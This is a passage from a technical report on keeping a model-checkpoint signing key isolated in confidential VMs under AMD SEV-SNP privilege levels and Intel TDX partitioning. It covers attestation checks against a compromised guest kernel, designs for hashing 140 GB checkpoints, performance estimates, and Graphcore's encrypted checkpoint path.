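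2. Wait until all of them have arrived.
3. Remove the alias.
4. Clear the cached translations on each virtual CPU before it enters the L2 VM again.

A hostile host can ignore the request in step 1, so L1 must not treat the page as private until step 4 is complete. Setting aside the signer's memory at boot and never sharing it avoids the problem.

L1 also has to emulate whatever the training VM can't do directly. By default, every access to the processor's model-specific registers exits to L1, and L1 must be able to handle some exits it didn't request. A bug in any of these handlers could give an attacker control of L1, and with it the signing key and the whole training VM. The signer's 120-byte request format would probably be a small part of L1's attack surface.

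One setting lets an L2 VM use unencrypted memory that the host can also access, and another lets it call the host directly. Both are off by default. Intel advises L1 to allow direct calls only if it trusts the L2 VM to treat the host's answers as untrusted. A compromised training kernel can't be trusted to do this, but enabling the calls adds little risk to the signer. The host's answers can't create an alias for page K, and the attacker could probably exchange data with the host over the network anyway.

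### The signer in its own L2 VM

A developer could also leave only the manager in L1 and put the signer in a second L2 VM beside the training VM:

| Page | L1 VMM | Training VM | Signer VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1's own code and data | Full access | None | None |
| K: signing key | Full access | None | Read and write |
| R: requests | Full access | Read and write | Read and write |
| W: weights | Full access | Full access | None |

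A bug in the signer would then no longer expose the training VM, because the signer could reach only its own pages and R. Bottomley points out that TDX lets two parts of a VM share a communication area even if they distrust each other. The two L2 VMs are peers, and neither can change the other's permissions. On AMD, by contrast, a signer at VMPL1 would be more privileged than a guest kernel at VMPL2 and could restrict the kernel's access to memory.

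A request now takes two switches in each direction. The training VM exits to L1, which enters the signer VM. When the signer finishes, it exits to L1, which resumes the training VM. The signer can't identify which VM wrote to page R, so L1 must pass on only the training VM's requests and mark each one with its origin. L1 must also restore the correct registers at each switch and keep the training VM from accessing K. Finally, L1 must leave off the two optional settings that would let the signer use unencrypted memory and call the host directly, so that the signer can communicate only through L1 and page R.

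L1 could still read K, since Intel gives it access to every private page. L1 would also still handle all the training VM's exits, so the largest attack surface would remain in the most privileged code. For a signer that parses one short, fixed-length request, the gain is modest and probably doesn't justify an extra operating environment. The gain would be larger for a vTPM, which has a much larger command set.

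The signer VM would need software written for this purpose, because each L1 VMM can support only one unmodified VM (Intel, 2023) and the training VM would be the natural choice.

### Compared with AMD's levels

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Four levels, ranked from VMPL0 to VMPL3 | One L1 VMM and up to three L2 VMs of equal rank |
| Who performs the switch | The hypervisor | The TDX module |
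| Can the host skip a call to the signer? | Yes, but the guest kernel can detect it | No, but it can stop the virtual CPU |
| Where the permissions are | The reverse map table | A secure page table for each VM |
| Who can change permissions | Each level, for the levels below it | L1 only |
| Who accepts new private memory | VMPL0 | L1 |
| Who handles most exits | The guest kernel, through requests to the hypervisor | L1 |

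*COCONUT-SVSM on KVM* (Rödel and Hopkins, 2024) also lists switching inside the guest as a way TDX differs from AMD. This makes the signer simpler to call, but it doesn't make the key much safer, because AMD's hypervisor can't read the signer's memory or registers either.

An SVSM can stay small because the guest kernel handles most exits, whereas an L1 VMM is itself a hypervisor and has to do much of the emulation work. In return, the L2 VM can run an operating system that has not been modified for TDX. Fang, Dong and Yao (2024) note in *Intel TD Partitioning and vTPM on COCONUT-SVSM* that an unmodified guest runs more slowly, and that modifying it to use unencrypted pages and call the host brings performance close to that of an ordinary TDX guest.

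If the only aim is to protect a signing key, AMD's arrangement probably needs less trusted code. A developer who needs to run an unmodified training image may prefer Intel's, because running that image on AMD would require COCONUT-SVSM's paravisor mode, which is still only planned.

### Arm's planes

Arm's confidential-computing architecture has a similar feature, called planes. Bonzini groups it with AMD's levels and Intel's partitions because all of them keep several copies of a virtual CPU's registers and provide a way to switch between them. A signer should fit the same pattern, but Bonzini's description doesn't cover memory permissions, which determine whether the training code can read the key. The software isn't ready either, as COCONUT-SVSM's plan still lists a first port to a non-x86 processor as future work.

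### The state of the software

Version 1.5 of the TDX module introduced partitioning. Intel published beta source code for that version in November 2023. By then, Microsoft Azure had deployed partitioned trust domains on its Hyper-V hypervisor, in the DCesv5 and ECesv5 series of VMs. Intel's article on that deployment doesn't describe any way for a customer to add a signer to L1.

In the article, Intel compared partitioned trust domains with ordinary VMs on the same kind of server, using 16 virtual CPUs and 64 GB of memory. Compute-heavy benchmarks ran 2% to 3% slower. At full load, a Windows web server handled about 15% less traffic and a Linux one 9% less. At moderate load, both handled 6% less. Intel attributed most of the losses to extra copying through unencrypted memory and to the switches. These were early results from prerelease software, and they combine the overhead of TDX with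 that of partitioning. Intel didn't time individual switches, so there is no figure to compare with the 7 microseconds on AMD.

TDX is well established on Linux. The CentOS Virtualization SIG, which packaged early versions, has archived its project because all the upstream projects now support TDX. Partitioning is less established. Intel's repository of modified host software for it, td-partitioning, is abandoned. At least one person who tried it got one L2 VM running but couldn't start the second one that a separate signer VM would require.

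The COCONUT-SVSM port is the most promising open-source route. In September 2024, Fang and colleagues had demonstration code that ran COCONUT-SVSM as the L1 VMM, with an ephemeral vTPM, and started an ordinary Linux kernel as an L2 VM. They had contributed the early boot stages to the main project, but its kernel still lacked TDX support and could not use multiple processors.

The work remaining in COCONUT-SVSM's late-2025 plan included booting in a partitioned trust domain, starting more than one virtual CPU and running unmodified guests. It also included a way to carry requests between the guest and the SVSM on TDX, initially for reading logs. A signing service would need a similar mechanism.

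KVM also lacks the host-side code for TDX partitioning. Rödel says his June 2026 patches should eventually cover TDX, among other technologies, but they implement the hardware-specific parts only for AMD. In some respects, TDX will require more from KVM than AMD's privilege levels do. KVM would have to supply page-table memory for each L2 VM, handle exits that come directly from it and resume L1 when asked. Until KVM includes that code, a developer who wants to try a signer in L1 on Linux will have to maintain a private version of KVM.

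### GPUs in an L2 VM

A large training run also needs its GPUs inside the L2 VM, and nobody seems to have published a test of this. Intel's list of TDX documents includes an April 2026 study of AI inference with an NVIDIA H100, in which data passes between the VM and the GPU through unencrypted "bounce buffers". The list's description of the study doesn't mention partitioning.

To use the same method in an L2 VM, L1 would at least have to turn on access to unencrypted memory. Interrupts might also slow the training. Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 that L2 VMs didn't support posted interrupts, which reach a running VM without stopping it, so a busy GPU might cause many extra exits.

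TDX Connect, a newer extension, lets a trust domain include approved devices. As with AMD's Trusted I/O, a designer must check which private pages those devices can reach. Page aliases limit what code in an L2 VM can read through the processor. The signing key would need the same protection from a GPU that the training software controls.

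## How a verifier learns where the key is held

Privilege levels and partitions can keep the signing key away from the training code, but a verifier outside the machine can't observe this directly and has to rely on an attestation report. A genuine report from the right VM isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the guest kernel could get one for their own key. If the verifier accepts that report, the attacker doesn't need the real signing key.

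The verifier therefore has to find out which part of the VM requested the report. AMD's reports include this information, but Intel's apparently don't, so on TDX the verifier has to infer it from the code of the L1 VMM.

### The privilege level in an AMD report

AMD's firmware interface specification (revision 1.57, January 2025) describes how software in a VM requests a report. When the VM launches, the Secure Processor generates four message keys, one for each VMPL, and writes them to an encrypted "secrets page" in the VM's memory. The software encrypts its request with one of these keys, and the hypervisor delivers the request but can't read it or change it undetected. Each key also has its own sequence numbers, which expose dropped or repeated messages.

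The request contains the 64 free bytes and the level that should appear in the report. The Secure Processor treats the message key as proof of the requester's own level, and allows that level or any less privileged one:

| Message key | Levels the requester can have in a report |
|---|---|
| Key 0 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Key 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Key 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Key 3 | 3 |

A report marked 0 can come only from software that has key 0. A report marked 2 is weaker evidence, because software at VMPL0, VMPL1 or VMPL2 could have requested it.

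The guest kernel needs the secrets page to find its own message key and the SVSM's address. If key 0 were still on the page, a kernel at VMPL2 could copy it and request reports marked 0 without accessing the SVSM's memory. It could also disrupt the SVSM's requests by using up sequence numbers. AMD's SVSM specification therefore calls for the SVSM to overwrite key 0 with zeros.

The specification mentions only key 0 here. If the signer ran at VMPL1, as Veil's protected services do, the SVSM would have to withhold key 1 from the guest kernel too. Otherwise the kernel could obtain reports marked VMPL1 and impersonate the signer.

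### A false key from the guest kernel

In the running example, the SVSM and the signer run at VMPL0 and the guest kernel at VMPL2. An attacker who controls the kernel generates a key pair, hashes the public key with the verifier's random number, and tries to get the result into a report marked 0:

| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Request level 0 with key 2 | The Secure Processor refuses |
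| Request level 2 with key 2 | A genuine report over the attacker's key, marked 2 |
| Read key 0 from the secrets page | Zeros |
| Have the hypervisor request a report | A report marked 0xffffffff, with zeros in the free bytes |
| Ask the SVSM for a report | A report marked 0, but over the SVSM's own keys |

The second attempt is the dangerous one because its report passes every check in the baseline scheme. The report has a valid signature, the expected launch measurement, recent firmware and the correct hash of the random number and the attacker's key. To reject it, the verifier must also require the privilege level to be 0.

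Checking the level alone isn't enough either. The training operator could start an ordinary VM without an SVSM, in which the guest kernel runs at VMPL0 and has key 0. The kernel could then put its own key in a report marked VMPL0. The verifier could detect this from the launch measurement, which wouldn't match that of an image with the expected SVSM. The verifier needs the measurement to learn what software was loaded at VMPL0, and the level to confirm that this software requested the report.

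The measurement also shows how the VM was divided at launch, because AMD expects it to cover the firmware's initial registers, which include the privilege level at which the firmware starts.

IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for telling verifiers what a correct AMD report should contain, already has a separate entry for the privilege level. Whoever builds the SVSM image could publish the required level along with the measurement.

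### The SVSM's attestation protocol

Since the guest kernel can't request a report marked 0, it has to ask the SVSM for one. AMD's specification defines a protocol for this:

1. The verifier sends a random number, or nonce, to the VM. The kernel passes it to the SVSM.
2. The SVSM assembles a manifest, which lists its services along with data from each one, such as a public key.
3. The SVSM computes SHA-512(nonce, manifest), which is exactly 64 bytes long, and requests a report at level 0 with this hash in the free bytes.
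4. The SVSM gives the report and the manifest to the kernel, which sends them to the verifier.
5. The verifier recomputes the hash from its own nonce and the manifest, and compares it with the free bytes.

The kernel passes the report and the manifest to the verifier, but it can't change the manifest without changing its hash. This only works if the SVSM builds the manifest itself. If the SVSM put any 64 bytes the kernel sent into a report marked VMPL 0, an attacker who controlled the kernel could get such a report for their own key.

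The manifest starts with 24 bytes of general information, followed by 24 bytes for each service and then the services' data. If the checkpoint signer were the only service and supplied only a 32-byte Ed25519 public key, the manifest would be 80 bytes long. The caller can also ask for a report on a single service.

On Linux, an ordinary program can use this protocol through special files. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the program writes up to 64 bytes of its own data, selects "svsm" as the service provider, and reads back the report and manifest. The necessary files have been available since Linux 6.10.

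The hash has a weakness that a verifier must allow for. It joins the nonce and the manifest without marking where one ends and the other begins, and AMD lets the caller choose the nonce's length, as long as it doesn't cross a 4 KB page boundary. A compromised kernel could exploit this:

1. The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce N.
2. The kernel writes a false 80-byte manifest F that lists the attacker's public key. It calls the SVSM and gives N followed by F as the nonce.
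3. The SVSM appends the real manifest M and returns a report over SHA-512(N, F, M).
4. The kernel sends the report to the verifier and claims that the manifest is F followed by M.

The verifier's hash matches, the level is 0 and the measurement is correct. If the verifier's software reads only the first 80 bytes of the manifest, it will accept the attacker's key. Requiring the manifest to be exactly 80 bytes long stops the attack, because the false manifest is 160 bytes. The signer's designer could also have the SVSM accept only 32-byte nonces. Linux's 64-byte limit doesn't help, because it restricts ordinary programs but not the kernel.

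The report also contains an identifier that stays the same for the lifetime of the VM. A different identifier in a later report usually means that the VM has restarted, which would explain a new signing key.

### From the endorsement key to the signing key

A vTPM takes a few more steps to verify because it can hold many keys, and the report authenticates only the endorsement key. On a physical TPM, a manufacturer's certificate authenticates this key. An ephemeral vTPM has no manufacturer, so Narayanan and colleagues put a hash of the public endorsement key in the report's free bytes instead. In AMD's protocol, the vTPM's part of the manifest serves this purpose. AMD added a second version of that part in March 2026, so the verifier should specify which version it expects.

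The endorsement key normally only decrypts. The verifier has to connect it to a key that signs, and TPMs have a standard procedure for this:

1. The vTPM creates an attestation key, which is a restricted signing key. The guest kernel sends its public part to the verifier.
2. The verifier encrypts a random secret for the endorsement key and attaches the attestation key's name, which is a hash of its public part and its attributes.
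3. The vTPM decrypts the secret only if it has a key with that name loaded.
4. The kernel returns the secret. The verifier can now conclude that the same vTPM holds both keys.

The verifier can then trust quotes that the attestation key signs. If the developer signs checkpoints with an unrestricted key, the attestation key can sign a statement describing the checkpoint key.

The verifier must read the attributes in these descriptions, because a TPM can also load keys made elsewhere. A compromised kernel could generate a key, load it into the vTPM and keep a copy. The vTPM's confirmation that it held the key would be true, but the attacker would have the key too. To rule this out, two attributes should both be set. "sensitiveDataOrigin" means that the TPM generated the private key itself, and "fixedTPM" means that the key can't leave that TPM.

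A vTPM that the host controls can produce quotes in the same format as a vTPM at VMPL0, so a verifier needs the report marked 0 to tell them apart.

### Migration and stored keys

AMD allows a confidential VM to have a migration agent, a second confidential VM that helps move the first to another server. During a move, the Secure Processor gives the agent the VM's internal records, which include all four message keys. A dishonest agent working with the hypervisor could use key 0 to request false reports. The records also contain the key that encrypts memory pages when the hypervisor swaps them out, so the agent could probably decrypt the page that holds the signing key.

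The attestation report has a field that identifies the migration agent. A verifier should reject a VM with an agent unless it has attested the agent too. A VM without an agent can also export itself, but only VMPL0 can request the export. The verifier would have to check the SVSM's code to learn whether the SVSM ever makes that request.

Keeping the signing key across restarts creates another risk. A signer could encrypt what it stores, as SVSM-KMS does, with a key that the Secure Processor derives for VMPL0. The privilege-level rule for reports also applies to derived keys, so the guest kernel can't obtain this one.

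However, AMD makes the launch measurement an optional input when deriving the key. If the signer leaves it out, a hostile host could start another VM on the same processor with its own code at VMPL0, derive the same key and decrypt the signing key. The VM's owner can prevent this by signing the VM's launch settings with an identity key, which AMD always includes in the derivation. Otherwise the signer must include the measurement, and it then loses access to its stored key whenever an SVSM update changes the measurement. The attestation report doesn't show which choice the signer made, so the verifier has to read the code.

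### Reports from an Intel trust domain

Intel's partitioning specification leaves the measurement and attestation of L2 VMs to the L1 VMM. It also states that partitioning doesn't change TDX's attestation architecture, which implies that a report describes the trust domain as a whole and has no field identifying the VM that requested it.

An L2 VM can't request a report directly. The only TDX module function it can call is the one that contacts the host, and only if L1 has enabled it. Any other call, including a request for a report, causes an exit to L1. The host can help turn an existing report into a signed quote, but the L2 VM still has no way to create a report with valid authentication data.

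L1 therefore decides what goes into every report. Suppose the signer runs in L1 and an attacker controls the kernel of the training VM. The attacker generates a key pair and requests a report over the public key. The attack fails if L1 rejects the request, but if L1 passes the attacker's 64 bytes to the TDX module unchanged, no field in the resulting report would let a verifier distinguish it from a report for the real signing key.

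A developer might add such a pass-through for convenience, because attestation tools in the training image are designed to request reports. A safer L1 would hash the training VM's data together with a label such as "training VM" and put the hash in the free bytes. It would use a different label for the signer's key, and the verifier would accept a signing key only if the hash included the signer's label.

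Before trusting a signing key on TDX, the verifier has to establish from L1's measured code that:

- L1 or the signer generated the key, and L1 never gives the training VM access to the page that holds it.
- L1 doesn't let the training VM choose the full contents of a report's free bytes.
- If the signer runs in its own L2 VM, L1 measured the signer's software before starting it and included the result in what it attests.

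On AMD, the verifier also has to trust the privileged code, but the level field shows whether that code made the request. On Intel, the launch measurement identifies L1's code, and the verifier has to infer everything else from what that code does.

The verifier must also check that debugging is off for the trust domain. When debugging is on, Intel lets the host read and change the domain's private memory and registers, including those of its L2 VMs, so the host could copy the signing key.

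### Who wrote the most privileged code

In the designs described so far, the developer chooses the software at VMPL0 or in L1. On a public cloud, the provider may have put its own software there, often a paravisor. A paravisor serves unmodified operating systems, whereas an SVSM, as Lendacky points out, is for guests adapted to it.

Microsoft's OpenHCL is an open-source paravisor. Intel's specification shows how a paravisor fits into a VM under Microsoft's architecture. It is in L1, the ordinary operating system is in one L2 VM, and Microsoft's protected compartment, VTL1, is in another. A signer in VTL1 would be separate from the training kernel, but the verifier would depend on the paravisor to attest the signer.

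If the provider runs a paravisor, the customer may be unable to add a checkpoint signer at the paravisor's privilege level. The paravisor's own vTPM may then be the only way to keep a key at a higher privilege level than the guest kernel. Moving the signer to a second confidential VM wouldn't avoid the provider's code, because that VM would probably have a paravisor too.

Second, the verifier has to decide whether to trust the paravisor. The launch measurement prevents the provider from secretly substituting a different version at launch, but without a reproducible build, the verifier has to trust the provider's claim about which source code the measurement represents. The verifier should also ask whether the provider can update the paravisor while a VM is running, since such an update wouldn't change the launch measurement.

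Narayanan and colleagues compared the main cloud providers in 2023. Google Cloud offered VMs with AMD's earlier SEV technology, and its hypervisor managed their vTPMs. Azure's attestation service issued a token to decrypt a confidential VM's vTPM state and disk. AWS offered NitroTPM, its own virtual TPM. Some providers ran the vTPM on the host and had published little about how it worked.

That comparison is too old to base a design on. Google and AWS have both added SEV-SNP VMs since then, and Microsoft has released OpenHCL. The comparison doesn't establish whether any of the three lets customers run their own code at VMPL0 or in L1 in late 2026, and the answer may differ between VM series at the same provider. A developer should check the provider's current documentation for the exact series.

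On AMD machines, the Linux file privlevel_floor contains the most privileged level the guest kernel can request in a report. A value of 0 suggests that the kernel runs at VMPL0, with no protected place above it for a signer. A higher value suggests that other software occupies VMPL0, and the developer needs to find out whose it is. If the file is missing, a paravisor may be hiding the report interface from the guest. Checking the file is a quick test when choosing a cloud, but it's no substitute for attestation, because a compromised kernel can put any value in the file.

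### The verifier's checks in order

1. Send a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. Check the report's signature and follow its certificates to AMD or Intel. AMD reports may use a key specific to the processor or one loaded for the cloud provider. Reject a report with a blank signature, which AMD's firmware can produce under some settings.
3. Confirm that the firmware is recent enough. An attacker who has extracted the hardware's attestation key can forge everything in the remaining checks.
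4. Confirm that debugging is off. On AMD, also reject any migration agent that hasn't been attested.
5. Compare the launch measurement with that of a reviewed SVSM, L1 VMM or paravisor. The review should cover how this code handles message keys, report requests and stored keys.
6. On AMD, require the signer's exact level, which is 0 for a signer in the SVSM. Intel has no equivalent check, so the review in step 5 has to settle who can request a report.
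7. Recompute the free bytes from the random number and the manifest, or from whatever labelled data L1 uses on Intel. Reject a manifest with an unexpected length or list of services.
8. Take the signing key from the attested data. With a vTPM, connect the endorsement key to the attestation key and then, if there is a separate checkpoint key, to that key. Check the attributes of both signing keys.
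9. Hash the checkpoint files and use the signing key to check the signature over the digest.

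## Who computes the checkpoint hash

A verifier who completes these checks knows which key signed the digest and which part of the VM held that key, but not which software computed the digest. In the simplest design, the training software hashes the checkpoint and the signer signs the result. The signer could instead compute the hash itself from a stream of bytes sent to it, from the guest's memory, or from the saved files in storage. Nobody seems to have published a checkpoint signer that does any of these, so the procedures below combine documented parts.

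The verifier hashes the files again, so a change made after the first hashing can ruin a checkpoint but can't make a false one pass. The dangerous changes happen before or during the first hashing.

### Signing a submitted digest

In this design, the signer is a signing oracle. The training software writes the checkpoint files, hashes them and sends the signer the 32-byte digest. The signer then adds its own fields and signs the record. The signature shows only that software in the training VM submitted the digest, so a matching file need not exist. A training operator who has trained a model on another computer can get it signed by bringing only its digest into the VM.

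If the training software computes the hash, the verifier has to trust the whole training workload, including the guest kernel, to hash the right bytes. An attacker can change the weights before hashing finishes or replace the digest before the signer reads it. The advantage is that the signer does almost no work and needs very little code.

### Streaming the bytes to the signer

1. The training software tells the signer how long the checkpoint is, and the signer starts a new hash.
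2. The software puts the next 64 MB in a shared buffer and calls the signer.
3. The signer copies this chunk to its own memory, adds it to the running hash and returns.
4. After the last chunk, the signer checks the total length, completes the digest and signs the record.

The signature now means that the signer received every byte of the checkpoint. The operator in the previous example would have to bring in all 140 GB, which is inconvenient but does little to prevent the fraud. The verifier still trusts the training workload to supply the right bytes, and an attacker can change each chunk at any time before the signer copies it.

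Streaming also lets the signer check that the file holds 70 billion weights in the expected layout and contains no invalid numbers. A copy of the model with a backdoor would pass these checks, so they mainly catch mistakes.

If the signer only hashes the chunk, it could read it directly from the shared buffer. SVSM-KMS, by Mei and colleagues, avoids copying this way. The signer would read each byte once and sign the digest of what it read. The signer must copy the bytes first if it reads them twice, for example to check the file's header and then hash it, because an attacker on another virtual CPU could replace a valid header between the two reads.

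The signer has to keep the running hash in its own memory between calls. If it returned the hash to the training software to store, an attacker could replace it with the running hash of another file.

Streaming works better with a signer in the same VM than with one in a second VM, because a second VM would have to receive all 140 GB over an encrypted connection.

### Reading the checkpoint in guest memory

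A signer at a more privileged level can read the checkpoint without waiting for the training software to send it. On AMD, this would work as follows:

1. The training software copies the whole checkpoint to a buffer in main memory and gives the SVSM the buffer's guest physical addresses.
2. The SVSM confirms that the addresses lie outside its own memory and refer to private pages.
3. It uses RMPADJUST to remove the guest kernel's write permission for those pages. It also makes sure that no virtual CPU keeps a cached translation that still allows writing.
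4. The signer hashes the pages in order and signs the record, while the training software writes the same pages to disk.
5. The SVSM restores the write permission.

The signature now means that the guest's memory held all of these bytes at the same time, while the training software could not change them. The content is fixed between steps 3 and 5, but the attacker can still put anything in the buffer before step 3.

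Veil, by Ahmad and colleagues, closes a similar gap. Its service checks a kernel module's signature, does the rest of the loading itself, and removes the kernel's write permission for the module's code. If the service left the loading to the guest kernel, an attacker with root could change the module after the check.

The protection is weaker for checkpoints because the weights come from the GPUs' memory, which the reverse map table doesn't cover. The GPU driver copies them to main memory, and a compromised guest kernel can alter them on the way. The verifier therefore still has to trust the training workload to supply the correct weights.

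Removing write permission prevents honest training software from overwriting half the buffer with the next checkpoint while the signer is still hashing, and it lets the signer read the data several times without copying it. If the signer only needs a digest, reading memory gives the verifier little more than streaming does.

The private-page check in step 2 is essential because if part of the buffer were unencrypted, VMPL permissions wouldn't apply to it, and the hypervisor and the guest kernel could change it during hashing. A designer who uses AMD's Trusted I/O must also stop approved devices from writing to the buffer.

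### Reading the stored files back

1. The training software writes the checkpoint to storage and sends the signer the file names and its own digest.
2. The signer, or a second VM that works for it, reads the files once from beginning to end and hashes them.
3. It compares the result with the training software's digest.
4. If the two match, the signer signs.

This signature means that the storage returned these bytes and that the training VM had reported a matching digest. Of the four designs, only this one checks the saved files themselves, so it also catches errors in writing or storing them.

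Without the comparison in step 3, the design would be less secure than signing a submitted digest. The host operator controls the disks, so it could replace the file just before the signer read it and get a signature on any model. With the comparison, the operator can only cause a mismatch, as long as the training VM sends its digest over a connection the host can't alter. The verifier again has to trust the training workload to supply the digest of the right bytes.

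A signer that reads the checkpoint file twice may sign data it never checked. Suppose a second VM with 64 GB of memory loads and checks the model's layout, then goes back to the start of the 140 GB file to hash it. The VM can't keep the whole file in memory from the first pass, so the host can return different data in the second. The VM has to check and hash the file in the same pass, or hash it in both passes and compare the hashes.

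A second VM can take as long as it needs without delaying training. It could run the model on test questions before the signer signs. An SVSM can't easily do the same, because it would need storage drivers and a file system, both of which COCONUT-SVSM's plan lists as future work.

| Design | What the signature means | Trusted for the bytes | When the content can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted digest | The training VM submitted this digest | Training workload | Until the training software hashes the files; the digest can change until the signer reads it |
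| Streamed bytes | The signer received all these bytes | Training workload | Until the signer copies each chunk |
| Memory read | Guest memory held all these bytes at once | Training workload | Until the SVSM removes write permission |
| Files read back | Storage returned these bytes, which match the training VM's digest | Training workload | Until the training software computes its digest; between passes if the signer reads twice |

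A compromised guest kernel can get a false checkpoint signed in all four designs. If the signer computes the hash, the kernel can't submit a digest without a file, but the signer still has no independent source for the weights.

### What it costs to hash 140 GB

If one processor core computes SHA-256 at 2 GB per second, hashing the checkpoint takes 70 seconds. That rate is an assumed round figure for a processor with SHA instructions, and a developer should measure it on the actual server.

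SHA-256 processes its input in order, so a second core can't help with a single hash. Tree hashing avoids this limit by dividing the file into pieces, hashing them separately and then hashing the list of results:

h₁ = SHA-256( "piece", 1, first GB )
h₂ = SHA-256( "piece", 2, second GB )
…
d = SHA-256( "root", total length, h₁, h₂, …, h₁₄₀ )

The labels "piece" and "root" keep an attacker from presenting a list of digests as file contents. With 16 cores, the busiest core handles nine pieces, so hashing takes about 4.5 seconds if memory can supply 32 GB per second. The result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the verifier has to use the same method and piece size. Someone who downloads one piece can check it against the signed root with the list of 140 digests, which is 4,480 bytes long.

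Reading the checkpoint in memory also requires changing page permissions, which takes time. We can estimate this time roughly from Veil, which added about two seconds to the boot time of a VM with 2 GB of memory. Ahmad and colleagues attribute over 70% of the added time to setting up the protected parts, which requires running RMPADJUST on every page. If all of that 70% was spent running RMPADJUST on the VM's 524,000 pages of 4 KB, each page took about 2.7 microseconds. This figure is probably too high for a checkpoint buffer, because RMPADJUST also had to access each page, which may have been slow during boot.

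At that rate, locking the 34 million small pages of a 140 GB buffer would take 90 seconds, and unlocking them would take another 90. With 2 MB pages, the buffer would need only 67,000 changes, and locking it would take about 0.2 seconds if each change took as long as one to a small page. The developer should therefore reserve the buffer at boot in large pages, which the hypervisor has to supply.

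A vTPM is a poor choice for hashing this much data. At a kilobyte per command, it would need 137 million commands. At 7 microseconds each, the switches between privilege levels would take 16 minutes, not counting the hashing itself. If a physical TPM took 9.4 milliseconds per command, the time Narayanan and colleagues measured for extending a register, it would need 15 days.

| Operation on 140 GB | Number | Estimated time |
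|---|---|---|
| Plain hash on one core | 1 | 70 seconds |
| Tree hash on 16 cores | 140 pieces | 4.5 seconds |
| Removing write permission, 4 KB pages | 34 million | 90 seconds |
| Removing write permission, 2 MB pages | 67,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| Level switches for 64 MB chunks | 2,200 | 15 milliseconds |
| Level switches for 1 KB TPM commands | 137 million | 16 minutes |

### Keeping the guest running

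The total work is small for a large server. If the VM has 64 virtual CPUs and saves a checkpoint every hour, 70 seconds on one core is about 0.03% of the VM's processor time. But a call to VMPL0 stops the virtual CPU that made it until the SVSM returns.

A 70-second call would disrupt other CPUs too. Guest kernels often message every CPU and wait for all of them to respond, for example after changing a page table, so one unresponsive CPU can hold up the others, including those that send work to the GPUs. Linux may also report a soft lockup, meaning that a CPU has stopped scheduling other tasks. Partly to avoid such lockups, COCONUT-SVSM's developers plan to add preemptive multitasking, which would let the SVSM interrupt a long job.

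A signer doesn't need that feature, because it can hash the checkpoint in chunks. At 2 GB per second, it hashes 64 MB in 32 milliseconds, saves the running hash in its own memory and returns to the guest. The guest handles any pending work and then calls the signer again. The full checkpoint takes 2,200 calls, and switching between the guest and the signer adds only 15 milliseconds in total. Smaller chunks would shorten each pause. With a tree hash, several virtual CPUs can call the signer at the same time, each for a different piece of the checkpoint.

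When the signer reads guest memory in chunks, the SVSM must keep the whole buffer locked from before the first chunk until the signer has hashed the last. The guest runs between calls, so if the SVSM locked one chunk at a time, the guest could change later chunks after the signer had hashed earlier ones. The signature could then cover a mix of data that was never in memory at one time. The training software can continue with the next step while the buffer is locked, as long as it works outside the buffer.

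### 00SEVen reads a running guest

*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) shows that software at VMPL0 can inspect a running guest whose kernel it doesn't trust. The system lets the owner of a confidential VM search it remotely for malware. An agent at VMPL0 reads memory and registers for the owner, while the guest's operating system runs at VMPL1. The agent extends AMD's earlier SVSM code, and the two total about 13,300 lines, including their device drivers.

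To get a consistent view, the agent first pauses the guest:

1. It asks the hypervisor to stop every virtual CPU that is running at VMPL1.
2. In the saved registers of each one, it clears a bit without which the processor refuses to run that virtual CPU.
3. It reads the memory that the owner asks for.
4. It sets the bits again and asks the hypervisor to resume the guest.

If the hypervisor ignores the request in step 1, the change in step 2 fails and the agent tries again. The owner then notices that the analysis isn't making progress. Once step 2 has succeeded, the hypervisor can't resume the guest early.

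The agent uses its own page tables, so the guest kernel can't redirect its reads. When the owner asks for an address in a guest program, the system follows the guest's page tables to find the physical page. The agent then checks that this page isn't in VMPL0's memory. A checkpoint signer that accepted ordinary program addresses would have to do the same. It would also need to track which pages are private. Schwarz and Rossow calculate that a record of this takes 1 MB per 32 GB of memory.

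They tested ten searches, such as listing the running processes or checking the table of system calls for changes. Median times were 65 to 157 milliseconds with the owner's program on the same server and an encrypted connection, compared with 68 to 151 milliseconds for an existing tool on an ordinary VM. The system also found all four Linux rootkits they tried, which are programs that hide an attacker's presence in the kernel.

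Reading a single 4 KB page over an unencrypted connection took 0.1 milliseconds, so reading 140 GB at that rate would take almost an hour. Most of that time went into passing messages and scheduling the agent, and a signer that hashed the pages in place would avoid most of this overhead. Schwarz and Rossow didn't try to read anything as large as a checkpoint, so 00SEVen is good evidence that the method works but not that it is fast enough at this size.

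The agent can also detect writes to a page by removing VMPL1's write permission for it. When the guest tries to write there, the agent carries out the write itself and lets the guest continue. The permission stays off, so every write to the page causes another interruption. Each interruption took about 0.74 milliseconds in the fastest setup with normal switching. At that rate, filling one 4 KB page eight bytes at a time would take more than a third of a second, so training software must avoid writing to a locked checkpoint buffer.

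00SEVen isn't designed to resist a hypervisor and a guest kernel that work together. Schwarz and Rossow explain that the hypervisor could delay the agent and warn the attacker, who could then remove the evidence before the pause takes effect. This matters for a checkpoint signer if the same company runs both the host and the training. An attacker in the guest already knows when the signer will read the checkpoint buffer, so the warning wouldn't help them falsify it, but it would help them prepare for an inspection of the guest kernel.

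### A hardware path for checkpoints

The signer could get a better source for the weights if the accelerator authenticated them before the guest kernel handled them. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues from Microsoft and Graphcore built something close to this in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022). Graphcore's IPU is an AI accelerator with 1,472 small cores and about 900 MB of on-chip memory. The researchers added encryption engines between the cores and the link to the host. A separate microcontroller, the Confidential Compute Unit, manages the keys.

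A checkpoint leaves the chip in these steps:

1. Before training, the owners of the model and the data check the chip's attestation report. Each then sends the control unit a random number along with its other secrets.
2. The control unit derives the checkpoint key from all the random numbers and loads it into the encryption engines. The training program never has the key.
3. When it is time to save, each core sends out its share of the weights in frames of up to 1 KB. It gives every frame a unique number that includes the checkpoint's number, the core and the frame's position.
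4. An engine encrypts the frame and adds a 16-byte authentication tag, which nobody can compute without the key.
5. If the job later resumes from this checkpoint, the engines check the tags and the cores check the frame numbers.

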